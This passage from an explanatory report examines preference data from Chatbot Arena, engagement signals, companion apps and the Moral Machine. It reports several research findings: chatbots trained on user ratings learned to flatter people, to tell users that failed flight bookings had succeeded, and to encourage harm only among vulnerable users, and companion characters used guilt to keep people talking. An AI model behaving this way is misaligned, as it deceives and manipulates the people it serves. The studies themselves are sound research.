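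The correction also leaves the votes unchanged. A developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it that long answers are better, unless the developer adds similar terms to the training. In the second round of RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. One chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot's gap behind Nvidia's version, after style control, shrank from 207 points to 35. Some of that gain is probably real, because 61 tokens is only about 45 words, which is too short for many questions, but the correction can't show how much.

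### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the version of Llama 4 Maverick that had done well on Arena was a separate, experimental one. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, writes that Meta tuned this version specifically to dominate the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, the experimental version produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. It fell on the leaderboard when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

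Surge AI also examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It competes with Arena for customers, and the figure is hard to take at face value. An expert would have disagreed with about half of the votes if users had chosen at random and never called a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's founding paper, had reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. Surge AI's criteria may have differed from the users', or its sample may have been unusual. Its examples are still useful. On a question about *The Wizard of Oz*, for instance, users chose the answer that misquoted Dorothy.

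The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how a developer could test many versions of a model on the leaderboard and release the one that scored best, while the scores of the others stayed private. They combined several sources of data covering 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that Meta had 27 unreleased models competing under disguised names on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

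The highest of several scores tends to be too high, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that noise. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average, enough to make an even match look like 53% to 47%.

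This advantage shrinks as new votes come in after the release. Arena calculated that it would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would eventually disappear. A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ, an assumption they made without evidence from Arena. The simulation therefore shows that an advantage exists but is a poor guide to its size.

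The disagreement is harder to settle when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. More votes would not remove a real difference between them. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. That is true if Arena's voters want what other users want. But if they especially like emojis, the developer has found the version that best exploits that preference, and its score will stay high however many votes come in.

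In its first public response, Arena pointed out that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because hiding the other scores was the problem. Arena later promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, it would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models under them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere. Every developer formally had the same access, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions benefits much more from it.

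### Training on Arena's data

Developers also get data from the battles, because every question has to reach the models that answer it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and that closed models together had received 61.4%. Arena replied that the researchers had undercounted open models, which it put at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about categories, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open models separately from those whose makers publish only the finished model. Together, the two groups come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

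To find out how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

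| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objects that the experiment can't show that a model would gain 112% on the real leaderboard, because no people voted in it. That objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

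The MMLU results are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model could become much better at explaining things to people without getting more multiple-choice questions right. To distinguish useful skill from an ability to please Arena's voters, the researchers would have needed a different group of people to judge the same models on questions of their own.

### Rigged and careless votes

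A high rank brings publicity and customers, so some people have a reason to vote for a particular model regardless of what it writes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) studies how dishonest votes could raise a chosen model's position. Arena's first defence is to hide the models' names, but this fails against anyone who can recognise a model from its answers. Arena also looks for users whose votes form suspicious patterns.

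Careless votes need a different defence. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examines how arbitrary votes would move three models in the ranking, and notes that Arena's filters were better suited to catching bots than to separating good votes from poor ones. Huang and colleagues used stricter filters in RSI Arena, counting a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers and ignoring votes from browsers that mostly failed that test. After this and other filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained in the first round. Yet voters had passed 100 of 102 check questions in which one answer was off-topic. People who skim can pass these checks because an off-topic answer is easy to spot.

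### Yupp and votes for money

Yupp, which launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors and more than 500 AI models, offered a stronger reward. Users spent credits to ask questions and earned credits by rating the answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), better feedback earned more credits, which users could exchange for cryptocurrency or ordinary money.

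Yupp's payments give people a reason to visit even when they have no question to ask, while Arena's free access to AI gives them little. Users would earn money fastest by asking short questions and picking answers without reading them, as often as the site allows and perhaps from several accounts. Paying more for good feedback helps only if the site can recognise it. If longer comments earn more, users will write longer comments or have a chatbot write them. If agreement with other users earns more, Yupp would have the ESP Game's problem, because people would vote for the answer they expect to be popular.

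Yupp's lead investor, a16z crypto, argues in *Investing in Yupp* that blockchains, shared records that are very hard to alter, would add another safeguard by letting everyone audit the votes and rewards. An audit can prove that nobody changed a vote afterwards, but not that the voter read the answers.

Yupp reported more than 1.3 million users and collected millions of preferences a month, but on 31 March 2026 it announced that it was closing. According to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), the company said that some AI developers had paid for its data but that it had never found enough demand. The founders also said that AI was moving from chatbots to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, so comparing two written answers mattered less, according to the newsletter writer Nico in *Paid to use AI*. Nico also cites reporting that developers had come to prefer experts'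 judgments to the general public's, and suspects that users tired of comparing answers once the novelty wore off.

The closure is weak evidence about paid votes. Yupp published no comparison between paid and unpaid votes on the same answers, so its data may have been good, bad or much like Arena's. There were buyers for the public's preferences, so Yupp didn't fail for lack of a market. Arena's revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, and the research firm Sacra estimated that Design Arena, which like Arena gives people free use of AI, was earning $60 million a year by July. But Arena had a two-year head start and a famous leaderboard, so the contrast with Yupp doesn't prove that free access is a better reward than money. Yupp's history does show that paying for votes can attract a large crowd quickly, but that this isn't enough to sustain the business.

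### Setting up the exchange

An organiser who can offer free access should show both answers first and leave the vote optional. This will produce fewer votes, but people who want only the answers can leave without adding noise. To test whether people who don't vote have different preferences, the organiser could choose a random 2% of battles and offer a small bonus for voting, which would be the same whether the user picks either answer or a tie. If an answer wins 69% of the ordinary votes but 60% of those with the bonus, the people who usually don't vote probably have different preferences. The battles with a bonus should also include check questions, because careless clicking could produce the same shift.

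A daily limit matters even more when the reward is money or credits than when it is points. The organiser should also show some of the same pairs of answers to unpaid volunteers, assigning people to the two groups at random where possible. If paid users are skimming, they may prefer long or heavily formatted answers more strongly than the volunteers do, or split more evenly on pairs where the volunteers have a clear favourite.

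Whatever the reward, the dataset should include the full answers and record whether the voter wrote the question. Later users can then estimate the effects of style, including features the organiser didn't think to measure. They can also check whether voters who wrote a question judge its answers differently from voters who didn't.

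## Training chatbots on likes, conversation length and return visits

Most conversations on Arena end without a vote, and many other apps never ask users to compare answers. Their developers can still learn from engagement signals, such as whether people press a thumbs-up or a heart, ask for a different reply, keep talking, or come back the next day. These signals are very easy to collect and don't interrupt users, but people can do any of these things for reasons other than how much they like the replies.

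### What a heart or a long chat records

Of these signals, a thumbs-up or a heart looks most like a vote, but few people give one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the heart reactions that people can add to replies from Meta's AI assistant. About one reply in a thousand received a heart. They counted all the others as negative examples, although most people who get a good answer just read it and move on. People also used hearts to say goodbye, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one.

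A retry, or request for a different reply, usually means that the first reply disappointed the user, but it can also mean that someone writing a story wants a second version. Conversation length is even harder to interpret. If the first reply solves the user's problem, the conversation ends there, so rewarding length penalizes replies that solve the problem immediately. Return visits happen after people have had time to judge the advice, but they also depend on habit, reminders, price and the available alternatives.

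Developers train a reward model on these signals by having it predict, for one reply at a time, whether the signal followed. If the model predicts a heart with probability p, the penalty is −ln p when the user gave a heart and −ln(1 − p) when they didn't. Unlike pairwise comparisons, in which the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, this method doesn't control for differences between users or prompts. If cheerful people tend to get cheerful replies and also give more hearts, the reward model will score cheerful replies higher, even if the tone of the replies didn't cause the extra hearts.

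### Chai's test on live users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model that the company had trained further on novels. The company trained a much smaller reward model on the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure.

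The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself did not change. In the main test, Chai assigned separate groups of new users to one of three reward models or to none, and followed them for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
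| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points and are relative to the group without a reward model. If 10 in 100 people would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% gain would raise that to 13.

The reward model that produced the longest conversations kept the fewest extra users. One that avoided replies people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but kept twice as many. Chai usually used conversation length to decide which reward models to put through the slower retention test, which could screen out the models that people would return to.

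Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so they provided little information for training. Reward models trained on the stars lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Delaying replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter, so differences in speed also affect comparisons of chatbots by conversation length.

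Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. They did not measure whether users enjoyed the extra time, felt better or worse for it, or had meant to spend it. They also did not report what the winning replies had in common, so readers cannot tell whether users got better stories or just more cliffhangers.

### How departures change the data

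Irvine and colleagues hoped to go on to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn, using the latest conversations. This creates a loop. When the developer releases a new model, some of the users who dislike it leave. Those who stay supply the next round of data, so the next model suits them better and drives away more of the others.

Departures alone can shift the data a long way. Suppose that an app starts with two equal groups, and keeps 90% of the first and 80% of the second each week. After ten weeks, 0.9¹⁰ or 34.9% of the first group remain, and 0.8¹⁰ or 10.7% of the second. The first group's share of users is then

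0.349 / (0.349 + 0.107) ≈ 76%

If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second like chatty replies, support for them rises from 55% to 68% even though nobody's taste has changed.

New arrivals slow this down but don't stop it. Members of the first group stay for ten weeks on average and members of the second for five, so if equal numbers from each group join every week, the first group settles at two thirds of users. If the developer then retrains the model on their data, and weekly retention becomes 92% for the first group and 75% for the second, average stays become 12.5 and four weeks, and the first group's share rises to 76%.

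Meanwhile, the app's satisfaction rate may rise simply because dissatisfied users leave. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the other 30 leave, the rate rises from 70% to 88%. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement in the chatbot, the developer has to count everyone who started with a given version, including those who left. Following the same people over time also helps, because it shows whether individuals changed their minds or the mix of users changed. Demographic weighting can't be relied on to correct for this, since the people who left may be the same age and from the same country as those who stayed.

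### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The chatbot also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI's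 teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares them with the rest. Users who got the update liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

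The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs data because both recorded users' short-term reactions, and a model trained to earn immediate approval is likely to do well on such a test. The expert testers were judging something else, so their vague unease was more informative than it seemed.

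Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That will help only if the company measures satisfaction by more than return visits, because the withdrawn update did well on those. Commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, after some users had complained that the safer GPT-5 felt cold, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

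### Why people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattering answers affect the people who get them. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time.

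Two experiments with 1,604 people followed. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, people were randomly assigned to an AI that took their side or one that didn't. The table shows how average ratings from people whose side the AI took differed from those of the other group.

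| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

A developer who trained on the quality ratings or on people's intention to return would therefore get the flattering chatbot, and its users would be less inclined to apologise. People didn't seem to notice the flattery, as they called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the other one.

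In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between approval and condemnation, and a balanced chatbot might have been rated as highly as the flattering one. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

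*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude in ordinary use. An AI classifier identified conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution or wrote someone's romantic messages word for word. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

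Users gave lower ratings when they could see the harm. They rated conversations well below average when they had sent Claude's words as their own, which they often regretted. They gave above-average ratings when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the ratings don't prove that people preferred the harmful one.

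They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers didn't substantially change the rate of harmful ones. So a reward model with broader training need not fully inherit the bias in raw thumbs ratings, but that training didn't remove the problem either.

### Harmful answers for a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

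Within a few rounds, the chatbot behaved badly in all four settings tested. It encouraged drug use and violence when users seemed to want encouragement. It played down the risks when people were considering something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a flight booking failed because of a technical error, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings to good news.

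Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An organiser who watches average ratings would probably miss a chatbot giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and sensible advice earns a thumbs-up from 10% of them and 90% of everyone else. Overall approval is then 88.4%. If the chatbot gives harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users alone, and 90% of them approve, overall approval rises to 90%, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

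The obvious remedies worked only partly. In the therapy setting, adding standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began talking people out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in chatbots that had become harmful.

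The experiments used only simulated users, for reasons of cost and ethics. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harm, and they call one of the settings unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can do when such users exist, but not how many real users respond that way. The 2% result shows that the training can have these effects even when such users are few.

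### Companion apps

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts and purchases, so the companies behind them have a strong reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how characters on six apps reply when a user tries to leave. They had an AI model chat briefly with the characters and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, a hint of a secret or some other pressure to make the user stay. None of the replies on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

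They then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot of their own design for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

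A developer using Chai's simplest label would have counted a manipulative farewell as engaging whenever the user replied, even to complain. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, another case in which chat length and return visits conflict as measures of engagement. But the audit doesn't prove that training on engagement caused the manipulation, and Chai's own app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps, at 13.5%.

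*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. A reward model trained on conversation length would favour romantic replies in either case.

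*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 chatbot users and found that those who used chatbots most intensively at the start also did so later, and relied on them more for companionship. Heavy users are therefore likely to supply much of an app's later data as well. The study also links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people. It wasn't an experiment, so the link may be partly due to lonely people turning to chatbots.

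A randomised trial gives firmer evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

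Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each week, people felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warmer chatbots, which brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health. People can therefore want to return to a chatbot even as they like it less, so a rise in return visits may hide falling satisfaction.

Outsiders rarely know what a companion app's training rewards. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tries to infer this from real transcripts using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would best explain observed behaviour. This could help regulators compare apps, but it can't show whether a pattern came from training on engagement or from the company's instructions to its chatbot.

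### What a quick vote misses

Han and colleagues nevertheless make a serious case for using behaviour. They argue that paid experts follow guidelines written by researchers, so a model trained on the experts' judgments learns what researchers think people want. Users have their own goals and can find out whether an answer worked. Someone comparing two travel plans can only guess which is better, but a person who comes back to plan another trip has tried one of them.

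Behaviour can also reveal problems that people wouldn't mention in a survey or notice in a side-by-side comparison. Chai's users gave most replies four stars, yet the company was able to use their retries to keep 25% more of them after a month. Delays also shortened their conversations, which a vote between two finished answers would not show. Long conversations may be good for some people, since De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness.

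This argument is most convincing when users can see the result for themselves, such as how a trip went or whether a piece of code runs. It is much weaker when the chatbot can change what users believe or want, because their later behaviour partly reflects its influence. For example, if a chatbot persuades someone that an imaginary conspiracy is real, their daily visits to discuss it are not evidence of good advice.

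### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to give engagement signals little weight. Han and colleagues tested this in Meta's live assistant. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and varied only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
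|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller weight produced about a third of the larger weight's gain in hearts and a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, although the smaller weight's gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Even the smaller weight nearly tripled the goodbyes. At the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply to every message. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this. OpenAI's experience suggests that a weight that looks safe by itself may not be safe in combination with other changes.

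A developer can detect slower effects with a held-out group. For several months, a random 5% of users get a chatbot without engagement training, and the developer compares them with everyone else, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Measuring only approval and return visits would repeat the mistake of OpenAI's A/B test, so the developer also needs other measures, such as whether the advice worked and how much time people spend with friends. Rare serious harms should be examined separately, because harm to 2% of users barely changes an average.

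The developer can counter the loop by inviting a random sample of new users to join a panel when they sign up, and paying them to judge later versions even if they have stopped using the app. Some will drop out of the panel too, but the developer will lose far fewer opinions than if it counted only active users.

Delayed ratings can account for answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that ratings after a few weeks would favour warm chatbots much less than ratings after one conversation. But waiting is slow, and people may forget which reply they are judging. *RLHS* (2025) instead shows people a simulation of what would happen if they followed the advice before asking for a rating. In three advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ones, while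 satisfaction stayed high. The method needs a believable simulation, which is feasible for advice about a purchase but much harder to produce for advice about a marriage.

Developers can also ask people what they endorse on reflection. For example, they might replace "Did you like this reply?" with "Is this how you want the chatbot to answer when you are angry with a friend?" This could help because people in the experiments on farewells stayed longer but recognised the manipulation when researchers asked about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may value flattery less once someone has pointed it out. Nobody in these studies trained a chatbot on such answers, so a developer should try the question on a small random sample of conversations first.

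Both kinds of question fail when people don't realise anything went wrong. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, and would presumably still have given a good rating a month later. To find such cases, the developer needs trained reviewers to read a sample of conversations, with users' permission, including extra ones from people who seem isolated or in crisis.

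## Who plays, and how to correct for it

The people who play a game can differ from the population the organiser wants to know about. Some people never hear of the game and others hear of it but never start, so their preferences are not recorded. Of those who start, some stop after one round while others play for weeks. This is called self-selection, because people decide for themselves whether and how much to take part.

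Suppose half of a population is younger and half is older. A game asks players to choose between a cartoon and a photograph. Younger people choose the cartoon 70% of the time, and older people choose it 30% of the time.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People in the population | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who hear of the game | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| People who start playing | 300 | 100 |
| Votes per player | 30 | 10 |
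| Total votes | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Younger people are 1.5 times as likely to hear of the game, twice as likely to start once they have heard of it, and cast three times as many votes once they play. These moderate differences multiply, so younger people cast nine votes for every one from older people. Cartoons therefore get 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66% of the votes, in a population that is split 50–50.

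A short formula gives the size of this error for any game:

bias = covariance between a person's number of votes and their preference / mean number of votes

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here, they are the number of votes a person casts, which is zero for people who never play, and the person's preference, defined as their chance of choosing the cartoon. Younger people average 0.9 votes each and older people 0.1, with an overall mean of 0.5. Younger people are 0.4 above the mean for votes and 0.2 above the mean for preference, while older people are equally far below both means. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing this by the mean of 0.5 votes gives a bias of 0.16, so the votes overstate the preference for the cartoon by 16 percentage points.

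Collecting votes for longer doesn't reduce the bias. If everyone voted twice as often, the covariance and the mean would both double, and the bias would stay at 16 points. Unequal activity alone doesn't bias the average, because the covariance would be zero if the most active players had the same tastes as everyone else.

### How many people a dataset really contains

Unequal activity does make the average less precise, because a few people's tastes count for so much. The effective number of players is the number of equally active players who would give an equally precise average:

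effective number = n / (1 + cv²)

where n is the actual number of players and cv is the standard deviation of votes per player divided by the mean. Zhou's 188 players in Armchair Commander averaged 87 judgments with a standard deviation of 194. That makes cv about 2.2, and the effective number about 31.

The difference matters most when people's tastes consistently differ. If half of all players always preferred cartoons and half always preferred photographs, 16,000 votes from 16,000 people would measure the split to within one percentage point. With 188 equally active people, the margin of error would be 7 points either way, and with an effective number of 31 people, it would be nearly 18. If everybody had the same taste and only made random slips, the number of people would hardly matter.

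One of Zhou's players labelled over 2,000 images, an eighth of the data. Leaving that player out would raise the effective number of players from 31 to about 46, which would give a better estimate of what players like despite the smaller dataset. Some of the inequality in how many images players labelled also comes from Zhou's screening, because the players it removed have low counts.

Thirty-one effective players may still all be the same kind of person. Zhou suggests that fans of a historical war game know more history than other players and may therefore label more accurately. That would help with questions that have a right answer, but on questions of taste the data might only reflect what these fans like.

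### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that MIT's Media Lab launched in June 2016, shows how far a self-selected crowd can be trusted. Its creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, call it a "serious game" in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click the outcome they prefer.

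Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas, with two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, people against pets, and larger against smaller groups, plus one random dilemma. The site also randomly varies whether characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. These nine factors give about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey.

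Players earned no points or prizes. After each session, they saw which characters they had spared most and how their priorities compared with the average player's, and they could share these results on social networks. The comparison might have influenced anyone who played again, so Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each person's first completed session. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same.

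By December 2017 the site had recorded 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely one type of character was to survive than the other, averaging over the dilemma's other features. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, which corresponds to players sparing the young in about three quarters of direct choices between the two. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians who were crossing legally.

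### Who played it, and what the checks covered

About 586,000 players gave some information about themselves, and only 27% of them were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which reuses the survey, finds that most were under 30.

Awad and colleagues checked whether this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match the US Census Bureau's survey on gender, age, income and education. Only the second-smallest effect, the choice between passengers and pedestrians, changed direction or rank. They also found that no preference reversed when they split players by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. For example, men and women both spared women more often, though the preference was stronger among women.

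These are good checks, but they cover only the minority of players who filled in an optional survey, and the reweighting covers only Americans. They also test the order of the effects more than their size, and an effect can shrink considerably without changing rank. Reweighting to census data also can't correct for players' interest in driverless cars, because no census records it. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as close to the tech-savvy public that might buy such cars early, and warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive.

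Preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French ties). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players in Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

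Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, because the clusters resemble ones found in earlier surveys. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its players' answers differed from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. This is evidence that the votes aren't noise, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all countries share. If young men who like technology answered in every country, and gave unusual answers in each, the differences between countries could still be accurate even though every country's figure was wrong.

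Another problem is that the worldwide averages weight each country by its number of players rather than its population. One country supplied 448,125 of the 2.3 million players, nearly a fifth, while some others supplied barely a hundred.

### Turning the votes into decisions

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using these votes to make a car's choices when every technical and legal way out has failed. They took 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million players and described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of children killed and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each player they then estimated a list of weights, β, in the formula

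P(a over b) = Φ(β · (a − b))

where a and b are the features of the two outcomes and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the Bradley-Terry curve. Averaging everyone's weights gives a single list. The car scores each available outcome with it and chooses the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, many common voting rules would accept the same choice, so a designer need not settle which rule is fairest.

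The averaged list made the same choice as a simulated vote of the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes, and in 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but these tests don't measure how well the models match the real players. Each player made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with only ten features, 30 comparisons per person gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters, and point to later work that improves each model by using information from the others.

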